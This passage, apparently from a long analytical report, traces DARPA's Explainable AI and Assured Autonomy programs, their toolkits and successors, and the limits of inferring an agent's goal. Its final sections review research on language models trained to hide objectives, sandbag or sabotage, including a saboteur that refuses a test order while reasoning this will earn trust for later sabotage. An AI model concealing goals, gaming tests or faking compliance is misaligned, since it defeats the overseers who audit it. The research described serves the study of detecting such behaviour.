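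Academics have mostly judged the methods. Atrey and colleagues made the sharpest criticism, of saliency maps, but one of them had also worked with the Charles River team, so the criticism did not come entirely from outside. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch wrong predictions and not just unfamiliar inputs, an objection that applies directly to the anomaly monitors Vanderbilt built for Assured Autonomy. More favorably, surveys by Milani and colleagues and by Saulières both include methods from Oregon State's team in their accounts of explainable reinforcement learning.

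The strongest evidence in XAI's favor is that three years after it ended, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office was paying for further work on part of the program's software.

### The XAI toolkit

DARPA had asked the teams for software that other people could use. Kitware, a computer vision and open-source software company, gathered the results into the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). *XAITK* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2021) gives the project two goals: to put the program's code, data, papers and reports in one public place, and to find operationally useful capabilities and help interested partners adopt them. The paper also describes two software frameworks, one for data analytics and one for autonomy, that let developers plug in explanation methods from different teams.

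Saliency is the part that has clearly stayed in use. *Xaitk-Saliency*, by Hu, Tunison and colleagues at Kitware, presents a package of saliency methods. According to XAITK, the package covers image classification, image similarity, object detection and reinforcement learning, and is intended for data scientists and developers. DARPA had started XAI for a different group, the analysts and operators who have to decide whether to act on a system's output.

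XAITK's next users were people who test AI models. The Chief Digital and AI Office runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops software for testing AI models across the Defense Department. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, Pentagon programs had been building their own test tools, with little guarantee that the tools would work together. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract for the second phase of its JATIC work, to be split between XAITK and a second package, the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK).

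The software has been adapted to this role. According to its release notes, XAITK-JATIC can produce saliency maps for object detectors and datasets that follow MAITE, a shared set of interfaces for AI test software. OpenTeams, another software company, includes XAITK in checkmaite, which combines several JATIC tools. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* describes methods that hide parts of an image and run the model again, much like the blurring experiments on Atari agents. These methods need no access to the model's internals, so they work with any classifier or detector.

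This generality makes the method slow. OpenTeams warns that a reasonable map of a single image may take 1,000 or more masks, and each mask requires another run of the model. At 50 milliseconds per run, one map would take 50 seconds, and maps for a test set of 10,000 images would take almost six days. At that speed, the method is better suited to investigating a few failures than to screening a whole dataset.

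A guide from NRTK shows how testers can combine Kitware's two packages. NRTK alters images to simulate field conditions, such as water droplets on the lens, and measures how much worse the model does. XAITK then produces saliency maps of what the model responds to before and after the change. The guide says testers will understand why a model fails, but saliency maps can't establish that. Suppose a detector misses a truck when droplets are added, and the bright area of the map moves from the wheels to the edge of a droplet. The droplet may have drawn the model's response away from the wheels, or it may just have hidden them. To find out, the tester would have to move the droplet and run the model again, as Atrey and colleagues did with the bricks in Breakout.

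In 2026, Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* still listed XAITK among the company's working tools, beside a newer one for generative AI. There are small signs that maintenance has slipped. In June 2026, the guide that combines the packages opened with an error message from code that had failed to run. At some point, Kitware also dropped the JATIC version of XAITK from the components that NRTK requires, but developers often remove such links for convenience, so this doesn't show that Kitware has abandoned the tool.

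XAITK has therefore entered the Pentagon's test infrastructure. The accounts from Kitware and OpenTeams describe the tools but not the results of tests, so they don't show whether XAITK has been used to decide if a particular system was fit for service. It is also unclear whether any fielded system has shown XAITK's explanations to its operators.

### How Assured Autonomy ended

It is also unclear whether DARPA published an assessment of Assured Autonomy as a whole, or exactly when the program closed. Neema had planned three phases over 48 months, from 2018 to 2022. The first phase had produced its vehicle demonstrations by January 2020, when DARPA (2020) wrote that formal safety assurances for autonomous systems still lagged behind the technology. Trade coverage such as ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program* repeated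 DARPA's account of its progress. The second phase added avoiding other aircraft in flight, which Boeing demonstrated in 2021. It is less clear what the third phase involved.

The Pentagon test office's May 2022 page doesn't establish when Assured Autonomy ended. It reproduces DARPA's synopsis of what the program "will prioritize" and lists William Martin as project lead in place of Neema. But the office wrote about XAI in the same forward-looking way on the same day, when XAI was already over. On its own page, DARPA promises publicly available tools for commercial and military use but gives no closing date or results.

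The closest thing to a final account is *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a set of undated slides in the Pentagon's technical archive. Its summary lists an assurance architecture and a toolbox, a community of researchers and practitioners in AI safety, workshops, a competition for neural-network verification, international collaborations, and papers at leading conferences. According to the slides, DARPA had released the toolbox through CPS-VO, an online community for research on computer-controlled physical systems, and planned to release it through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Pentagon folded that center into the Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022, so the slides probably date from that year or earlier.

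This list counts outputs but doesn't compare them with the numerical targets Neema had given bidders for design tools, monitors and physical trials. An assessor could have checked the program against each target. The teams' papers can't replace a final assessment because they describe different systems at different stages of the program. Without one, nobody outside the program can say how close it came to its goal of cutting physical trials a thousandfold.

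### The tools portal

DARPA refers people who want the program's tools to a website, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. In June 2026, most of the entries on its front page were placeholder Latin text, and the newest real item was a call for papers for a 2024 conference. The page also stated the program's goal and had a line on Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain, which it called the ALC Design Studio. There was little sign that anyone was maintaining the site, though that doesn't prove the software has stopped working.

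The teams' technologies were more substantial than the front page suggests. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, a nonprofit that specializes in formal methods. The team's section of the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists new ways to verify learned components, assurance cases that a computer can check, and automatic generation of runtime monitors. The team also worked on *contracts*, formal statements of what each part of a vehicle assumes about the others and guarantees in return. Contracts let engineers reason about a whole vehicle without analyzing all of its parts at once.

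It is unclear whether any of this work has since supported the certification of an aircraft or gone into a vehicle in service. DARPA had recognized at the outset that existing safety standards were an obstacle, because they were written mainly for systems with a human in the loop and did not cover machines whose behavior depends on what they have sensed before. A verification tool alone cannot remove that obstacle, because the authorities that certify aircraft would also have to agree on what counts as sufficient evidence.

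The research community has lasted better than the website. The third International Conference on Assured Autonomy, listed on the portal, was still seeking papers on runtime monitoring and formally verified AI in 2024, and had added the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The verification competition credited to the program in the slides is probably the one that drew 13 tools in 2026. This yearly contest, with shared problems and published scores, may be Assured Autonomy's most useful result for researchers. XAI gave up its common test problems and left no similar contest.

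### Later DARPA programs

DARPA continued to fund both subjects. In *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, DARPA says it has spent more than $2 billion on AI since 2018 under a campaign called AI Next, and that more than 30 programs are exploring techniques that include explanation and assurance. A later initiative, AI Forward, focuses on trustworthiness.

Two of the newer programs try to build assurance into the model from the start. In its 2022 call for proposals for one of them, ANSR, DARPA asked for algorithms that deeply integrate symbolic reasoning with machine learning. This brings back the readable reasoning of early AI, which DARPA had contrasted with learned models in its XAI call, and tries to combine it with a network's ability to learn from data. For example, a network might recognize the objects on a road while written rules determine who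 has right of way.

The second is CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which opened for proposals in February 2026. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that DARPA criticizes the industry for attaching reasoning software to a language model as an extra, which usually gives weak assurance. The agency wants the two built together, so that users get the speed and flexibility of learning along with proofs they can follow.

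A third program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests AI systems by attacking them. Kitware, which maintains XAITK, won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop software for SABER and take part in field tests of how well AI-enabled ground and air systems withstand attack (Kitware, 2026). All three programs cover similar subjects to Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy, but that alone does not make them formal continuations.

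### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The most direct successor came from the White House, which told DARPA in *America's AI Action Plan* to lead a program on AI interpretability, control and robustness against attack. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, dates the plan to July 23, 2025. According to Breaking Defense, the plan's reason was that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. DARPA had given much the same reason for XAI nine years earlier. The plan focused on large language models, which XAI's teams had hardly touched, so it did not evaluate their experiments. But it suggests that XAI's methods had not carried over to the new models well enough to solve the problem.

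DARPA's response is AI Forge, which it runs with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026, the three agencies held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which came out of the workshop, sets out research challenges for university teams.

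On interpretability, DARPA now wants testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a model's decision. Most of XAI's methods could not provide these. DARPA says many current methods give only "correlational insight", meaning they show that a feature mattered. Charles River's experiments on trained agents were an early attempt at causal explanation, on far smaller systems. DARPA also warns that automatic explanations may be fluent but untrue to the model, and may lead people to trust the model too much. XAI's psychology team had raised the same worry about trust, but its checklist for good explanations had no item on whether an explanation was true.

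The challenges on control go well beyond the "distant curiosity" of 2021. DARPA wants secure enclosures designed for AI agents that may be untrustworthy because their learned goals may have diverged from their operators' intent. It also wants evaluations that an agent cannot game by recognizing that it is being tested. The results would contribute to an assurance case that combines interpretability, monitoring and containment. In 2017, DARPA had assigned explanation and assurance to separate programs, each with its own teams and evidence.

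Riverside Research, a nonprofit, collects proposals, and a council of sponsors chooses which teams present their ideas and which receive awards. Each award lasts only 12 months. GovSignals, the company that operates the program's online platform, gives a first-round cap of $1.5 million per project in *About AI Forge*, with computing costs counted separately. DARPA had offered an XAI team about the same amount for a single year, and an XAI team could expect four years of work.

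The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reproduced a Department of War release in October 2026 that put AI Forge at $40 million. That would pay for 26 projects at the first-round cap if all of it went to projects.

Universities were interested, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. By late August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the first round had closed to applicants and the forum had 129 participating institutions, but no active projects or published results.

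GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the second round's challenges, which add a fourth area called AI Assurance. One of that area's two topics is how to maintain a defensible case for trusting a system as its mission and conditions change. Neema had set Assured Autonomy almost the same task, called dynamic assurance, and the program made the least progress there. AI Forge did not appear to have announced any awards by late November 2026, 16 months after the Action Plan.

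## Whether any method could reveal what a system is pursuing

Suppose an agent trains in a corridor that always has a coin at its right-hand end, and earns points for reaching it. After training, the agent walks right every time. It may have learned to get the coin or only to go right, and it will act the same in this corridor either way. The tank that prefers large targets poses the same problem, because the largest object on its training maps is always an enemy fort.

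Someone who starts out 70 percent sure that the agent is pursuing the coin should still be 70 percent sure after 10,000 recorded runs in the same corridor, because both goals predict every step equally well. They would need to see the agent in a corridor with the coin on the left.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Researchers call the attempt to infer a reward from behavior *inverse reinforcement learning*. It has no unique answer, even for an observer who sees everything the agent does. Take any reward $R$ and any function $\Phi$ that gives each situation a number, and define a second reward:

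$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation before action $a$, and $s'$ is the situation after it. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for one, because each move adds an amount that the next move, once discounted, takes away:

$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

This holds if Φ is zero wherever a run ends, or if runs never end and Φ stays within fixed bounds. The Q-values for the two rewards are then related by $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The same amount is subtracted for every action in a given situation, so the best action doesn't change.

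For example, a corridor has three cells, the agent stands in the middle one, and the coin on the right is worth 10 points and ends the game. With γ at 0.9, going right is worth 10, and going left first and then back to the coin is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Now let Φ be 100 in the left cell, 50 in the middle and 0 at the coin. Under the new reward, taking the coin gives −40 (10 − 50), stepping left gives 40 (0.9 × 100 − 50), and stepping back to the middle gives −55 (0.9 × 50 − 100). After discounting, going left first is worth −41.9 in total, compared with −40 for going right. The agent therefore still takes the coin, even though the new reward looks as if the designers wanted it to avoid the coin.

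This ambiguity does little harm to prediction, because an optimal agent acts the same under both rewards wherever the coin is. The difference between "get the coin" and "go right" does matter, however, because those goals lead to different actions once somebody moves the coin.

If a shaping reward in Lunar Lander followed this formula exactly, its correct reward bar would be the same height for every action. The speed and distance bars differed between actions, so either those rewards did not follow the formula exactly or the agents' estimates were inexact.

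An observer also has to assume how well the agent pursues its goal. A common assumption is that the agent usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

A large β describes an agent that nearly always picks the best action. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1 and β is 1, the agent picks the first about 73 percent of the time. Q-values of 4 and 2 with β at 0.5 give the same probability, and so do Q-values of −2 and −1 with β at −1. Behavior alone can't distinguish these three cases, even though the agent in the third has the opposite preferences and usually picks the action it values less.

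Nobody would seriously describe a trained agent in the last way, but individual mistakes raise the same question. A tank that fires on a large allied fort may be pursuing large targets, or it may be pursuing enemy targets and have misidentified the fort's side. Engineers would correct the first problem by changing the training maps or rewards, and the second by improving the agent's recognition of forts. Evidence from inside the network might distinguish the two.

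### What each family of methods takes as given

Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain an agent's whole policy, a sequence of its actions, or a single action. Goals are not a separate category. The survey defines the agent's goal at the outset as earning the highest total reward, the usual definition in the field.

The table compares each family of methods from the two programs on three questions. A system has the "wrong objective" if the objective it actually pursues differs from the specified one. The last column covers the teams' main published experiments.

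| Family | Does it use more than behavior? | Must someone supply the objective first? | Tested on a system known to have the wrong objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Yes, the network's scores on altered screens | No | No, but on agents that read a planted hint |
| Concept labels for neurons | Yes, the activity of neurons | No, but someone lists the concepts | No |
| Causal experiments | Mostly not, but they change the situation | No, but someone chooses what to change | No, but on a helper with a planted failure |
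| Counterfactual states | Yes, the network's summary of the screen | No | No, but on an agent that could not see its own ship |
| Mimic models | No | No | No |
| Extracted finite-state machines | Yes, the network's memory | No | No |
| Reward bars | Yes, the learned values | Yes, as a list of reward types | No, but they showed an overstated penalty |
| Search trees with After-Action Review for AI | Yes, the predicted futures | Yes, the facilitator states it | No, the flaws were wrong predictions |
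| Falsification | No | Yes, as a specification | No |
| Formal verification | Yes, the network's weights | Yes, as a specification | No |
| Anomaly monitors | Some do | No, but they need normal examples | No |

The methods that deal most directly with objectives, such as reward bars and specifications, need somebody to write the objective down first. The other methods don't, but they only identify which inputs or features matter, so people have to guess the system's purpose.

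### The case for the programs' methods

The programs' experiments show that looking inside a network can distinguish agents that behave alike. Saliency maps exposed the planted hint pixels, and reward bars exposed the 4-Towers tank's overstated penalty for harming allies, neither of which was apparent from watching the agents play.

The same tools would help with the corridor. A researcher could blur the coin and measure whether the network's preference for going right changes, or move the coin and watch where the agent goes. Neither test requires knowing the goal beforehand, and the second would show which of the two goals the agent has. A team that routinely used these methods would have a fair chance of catching a simple wrong goal before deployment.

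If blurring the coin weakens the agent's preference for going right, the agent may want the coin, or it may use the coin as a landmark that shows which way is right. The researcher would have to move the coin to tell these apart, and would only think to do so after suspecting that its position matters. This is easy to suspect in a corridor, but hard in a military simulation with hundreds of objects.

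The experiments also made the methods' task easier, because the researchers knew where the hint was, the people who found the ship-blind agent knew that one of the two agents was faulty, and the overstated penalty concerned a reward type that already had its own bar. The hinted agents used a wrong source of information, the blind agent lacked some information, and the tank had a distorted estimate, but none of these systems had a wrong goal.

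### Pacman agents with different rewards

Later researchers came closer by giving agents different goals and asking people to identify them. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One used the game's usual scoring, which gives the most points for eating ghosts after they turn blue. Another earned points only for eating power pills, which turn the ghosts blue. The third earned one point for every step it survived. The researchers preferred varying the rewards to hiding part of the screen from the agents, because people had to work out each agent's strategy instead of spotting an object that it ignored.

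The study grew directly out of Explainable AI. Matthew Olson, who had led the work on counterfactual states at Oregon State, co-wrote it. The team built a simpler way to draw such states and compared it with Olson's earlier method. The new method sorts recorded screens into groups by the action the agent chose, then trains a network to redraw a screen from one group as if it belonged to another, much as other networks turn pictures of horses into zebras. Training rewards redrawn screens that look like the real game, that a second network assigns to the intended action, and that turn back into the original when redrawn again.

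Huber and colleagues fed the altered screens back to the agents to see whether their actions changed. On the Pacman agents, they did so 46 to 59 percent of the time with the new method and 20 to 28 percent with the older one. On the Space Invaders agents that Olson had used, the older method succeeded 17 to 18 percent of the time. Most of the pictures that helped people find the ship-blind agent therefore showed changes that would not have altered its action. Huber and colleagues think the pictures helped anyway because they left unchanged whatever the agent ignored, which was enough to reveal a blind spot.

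The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 81. All participants saw five important moments from each agent's play, and some also saw a counterfactual state for each moment, generated by one of the two methods. For each agent, participants chose from a list of six objects up to two that they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one.

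| | No counterfactuals (30 people) | Older method (28 people) | New method (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points, out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

The new method beat both alternatives, and its lead over the control group, which saw no counterfactuals, was large (p = 0.001). Part of that lead may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals, which removed seven people from the new method's group but could not remove anyone from the control group. The 23 people left in the new method's group may therefore have been more careful than average.

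Knowing the agents' strategies did not help people choose between them. When asked which of two agents should play for them to score more or survive longer, the three groups did equally well. Huber and colleagues point out that the choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn far more points from blue ghosts. An operator who has learned what a drone is pursuing would still have to judge what results that would produce.

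The method also has a weakness that the study could not show. It learns only from recorded screens and the actions that went with them. A coin-seeking agent and a right-going agent would leave identical records in the training corridor, so the method would draw the same counterfactuals for both. Olson's older method uses the network's internal summary and could in principle tell the two agents apart, though its pictures are less reliable.

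### Driving agents and reward bars

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test of Oregon State's reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway with rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. An agent nicknamed "Fast and Furious" earned 8, 5 and 1 for these, respectively, while "The Good Citizen" earned 1, 3 and 8.

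The study also varied which moments people saw. Some participants saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS, a summary program that selects those where the agent's choice matters most. On the highway, these were the moments with the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values. If three actions are worth 10, 9 and 2, the gap is 8. Other participants saw moments chosen at random. Half of each group also saw reward bars. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent.

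After screening, 127 people took part in the highway study and 159 in a similar one with three Pacman agents. The bars significantly improved people's answers in both studies. The choice of moments helped only in Pacman, and only for people who did not see the bars. To show how hard the task was, the table gives the share of people who recognized that the highway agent "Fast and Furious" put speed ahead of changing lanes.

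| | Random moments | Moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Without reward bars | 18% | 26% |
| With reward bars | 44% | 55% |

Guessing among three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. People who watched the driving without bars did worse, but the groups were so small that the difference may be due to chance. For the Pacman agent that put blue ghosts first, only 31 percent got the comparison with normal pills right, even with both aids.

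These studies come closest to testing whether people can find out what an agent is pursuing, but their design favored the bars. The Pacman rewards did not directly match the agents' preferences. An agent with the standard weights earned 1 point for a normal pill and 20 to 160 for a blue ghost, yet it concentrated on normal pills because the maze holds so many of them. Septon and colleagues therefore determined each agent's preferences by watching its Q-values and actions over several full games. The bars displayed the same Q-values, so they gave participants part of the evidence used to set the correct answers.

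The agents also learned with the Hybrid Reward Architecture, the rule that had left the Cliffworld agent walking into a wall. Under this rule, the bars can predict points that the agent will never collect. But the agent adds up those same numbers to choose an action, so the bars remain a fair guide to what drives its choices, even though they predict poorly what will happen next.

Both studies gave people a short list of possible priorities that included the right one, so nobody could have discovered a priority missing from the list, such as a preference for the left side of the maze. Someone examining a real system has to write the list themselves.

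### Searching language models for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, removed that list. In what Anthropic called an *auditing game*, they trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers, who did not know what it was, to find it. The objective was to get high scores from *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, and it included those features even when they made its answers worse. It had also learned to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective.

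That result is better evidence that examiners can find an unknown objective than anything from the DARPA programs. But it comes from a single model, and the teams were experts who knew there was something to find.

One important tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the activity inside a language model into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. The agent found the objective in only 13 percent of attempts, and its main weakness was that it fixed on early guesses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding the objective.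 Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on a new case.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from publicly available parts (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The rebuilt model catered to the supposed tastes of reward models in ways such as adding the populations of countries in parentheses, using needless decimal points, recommending films and urging people to vote. The researchers had kept five of the tastes out of the later stage of training that rewarded the behavior, and the model catered to those too. This is good evidence that it was pursuing an objective, because a model that had only memorized a set of rewarded habits would not have catered to the other five tastes.

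Questioning the replica did not reveal the objective once the researchers had trained it to hide that objective. Examining the model's internals gave a clue, because one sparse autoencoder feature became active wherever the model catered to any of these tastes, linking otherwise unrelated habits. The feature also responded to chemistry and technology in ordinary text. The researchers ran no auditing game, so they could not say whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

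### Fifty-six planted behaviors

Testing on a single planted objective can't show which tools work in general, so AuditBench uses 56 models, made by planting 14 behaviors in four ways each. Some behaviors resemble goals, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or steering users into emotional attachment. Others are closer to habits, such as growing peppier as a conversation goes on. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses, only one of which had to be right for the attempt to count as a success.

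| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting from words supplied for the answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavior test | 30.9% |
| Changing the network's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

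The most successful tools read only the model's output, though they obtained it in unusual ways. Tools that read or changed the network's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest type of model. That type had learned its behavior from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, the internal tools lowered success by more than three percentage points.

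Sparse autoencoders still helped in individual cases. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the investigator's successes from 1 in 16 attempts to 8, but automatic prompts that supplied the start of an answer achieved 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests by hardcoding the expected answers, the autoencoder identified features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. XAI's researchers had seen the same problem in people, who could read the saliency maps and reward bars and still mispredict what the tank would do.

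The results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that internal tools were key, but the investigators had different tools. AuditBench's did not include a search of the training data, and its models had acquired their behaviors in different ways. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) found that the choice of test model matters a great deal.

Researchers planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained the models in seven ways and matched them so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Four methods of reading the network gave very different results across these versions. Quirks were often harder to read when they were mixed into the model's original training, as might happen by accident, than when they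 were added afterward. They were much harder to read when the model had learned them from another model's answers. The researchers concluded that the usual test models reveal little about how well such methods would work in practice.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports strong results for an internal method. Researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promotion of an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. The features that stood out most corresponded directly to the planted objective. Suppressing them removed the behavior completely, and the models' answers to control prompts remained free of it. The neuron labels in XAI needed this kind of switch-off test, which supports the claim that the features caused the behavior. But the researchers found the features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with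 prompts that did not, and only someone who already knew the objective could choose those prompts. The models were also made by training small add-ons to existing ones, the kind of training Szablewski and colleagues warn about.

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. Anthropic gave AI predictors a transcript and a claim that a specific change to the prompt would change the model's behavior, and asked whether the claim was true. None of the predictors that could also read the model's internal activity, through one of three tools, did better than a predictor that saw only the transcript. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that *activation oracles*, language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, had not clearly helped AI investigators. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that help with planted behaviors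 may not help with behaviors that arise naturally.

### Whether the tools descend from Explainable AI

The Pacman and highway studies use the XAI program's own methods, but the language-model audits mostly don't. AuditBench traces sparse autoencoders to work from 2023 and another of its tools for examining model internals to a 2020 blog post, and it cites none of the XAI teams' papers. The output-reading tools that did best depend on how language models generate text. The XAI teams studied image classifiers and game-playing agents, so the program could hardly have produced those tools.

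Sparse autoencoders still resemble network dissection in attaching names to parts of a network, but they find the parts first and name them later, so they don't need a fixed list of concepts. The searches of training data that helped in 2025 link an odd preference to the experience behind it, which is the step Milani and colleagues wanted to add to reward bars.

The auditing game is closest to the program's work. XAI's researchers planted hint pixels, a blind spot and a poisoned helper, then asked people to find the problem. In the audits, researchers plant an objective instead of a defect and don't give examiners a list of possible answers. Researchers could run such a game on an XAI agent by training the tank on maps where the largest object is always an enemy fort, giving people saliency maps and reward bars, and asking them what the tank is trying to do.

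### Limits that hold for any goal

Assured Autonomy takes a different approach that doesn't require knowing the goal, because a proved limit applies whatever the system is pursuing. If verified software makes a robot stop when it is too close to a point, the robot stops whether its network's goal is to deliver a package, save energy or hit a wall. Engineers don't have to interpret the network or determine whether it learned to "get the coin" or "go right".

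This is a serious argument because it avoids the weakest steps in explanation, where someone has to notice a pattern, propose a goal and judge whether an explanation is true. The limit holds even on inputs that no examiner thought to try, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. An enforced limit, unlike a proof about one network, also survives retraining.

Its weakness is that people have to write the list of hazards. For example, under one rule the tank never fires on an ally while an enemy is available. A tank whose goal was to destroy allied forts could follow this rule by destroying every enemy first. The engineers who wrote the rule were thinking of a tank that makes mistakes. They would need a different rule for a tank that prefers to attack allies, and would have little reason to write one unless they suspected that preference.

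A wrong goal can also lead a system repeatedly to whatever the list leaves out. In an invented example, engineers guard against nine of ten kinds of accident. A careless system that is equally prone to all ten would have 100 accidents without the safeguards and about ten with them. A system whose goal leads to the tenth kind may have nearly all its accidents there, so the safeguards would hardly reduce the number, even though the proofs would be equally correct in both cases.

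The argument is therefore strongest for machines with few ways to do harm. An aircraft taxiing on a runway can leave the pavement, hit something or stop where it shouldn't, and engineers can write rules for most of these. The argument is weaker for a military vehicle that chooses targets, and weaker still for a language model that writes code and gives advice, because nobody can list in advance everything such a system should not do.

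Knowing a system's goal would help engineers write its specifications. If saliency maps showed that a tank responded mainly to size, engineers could add a rule about large allied forts and search for violations in simulation. But DARPA ran explanation and assurance as separate programs, with no routine way to turn a finding from the first into a specification for the second.

### Systems with a reason to mislead their examiners

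Neither program appears to have tested a system that had a reason to mislead the people examining it. The faulty systems in their experiments had simple faults, and their training did not reward them for looking better under examination than they were in use.

Some XAI systems had a weak version of such an incentive. Training a network to reproduce people's explanations rewards it for resembling them, whether or not its own explanations are true. The network could therefore produce a convincing false account without anything like an intention to deceive.

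Some of the two programs' methods would work better than others against a system that misled its examiners. A proof covers every input in its range, so a system could not defeat it by behaving well only during tests. Explanations that people judge by eye are more vulnerable, as is any test that the system could recognize as a test. The language-model audits suggest that catching such a system is hard. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their partners built models to mislead a team of examiners. The team classified only one of five correctly, and two of five after gaining more access.

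Examiners did better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs within two hours, using only transcripts of their behavior. The automated auditor's own summaries and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, and it was lost when the auditor combined about 2,100 of them for each model.

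One of those transcripts shows why good conduct in a test proves little. A saboteur received an urgent order to release another AI model without authorization. It checked the claimed authority, found that it did not exist, and refused. In its written reasoning, it had considered whether the order was a test and noted that refusing might win it the trust and freedom to do real sabotage later. An examiner who saw only its actions would have counted the refusal in its favor.
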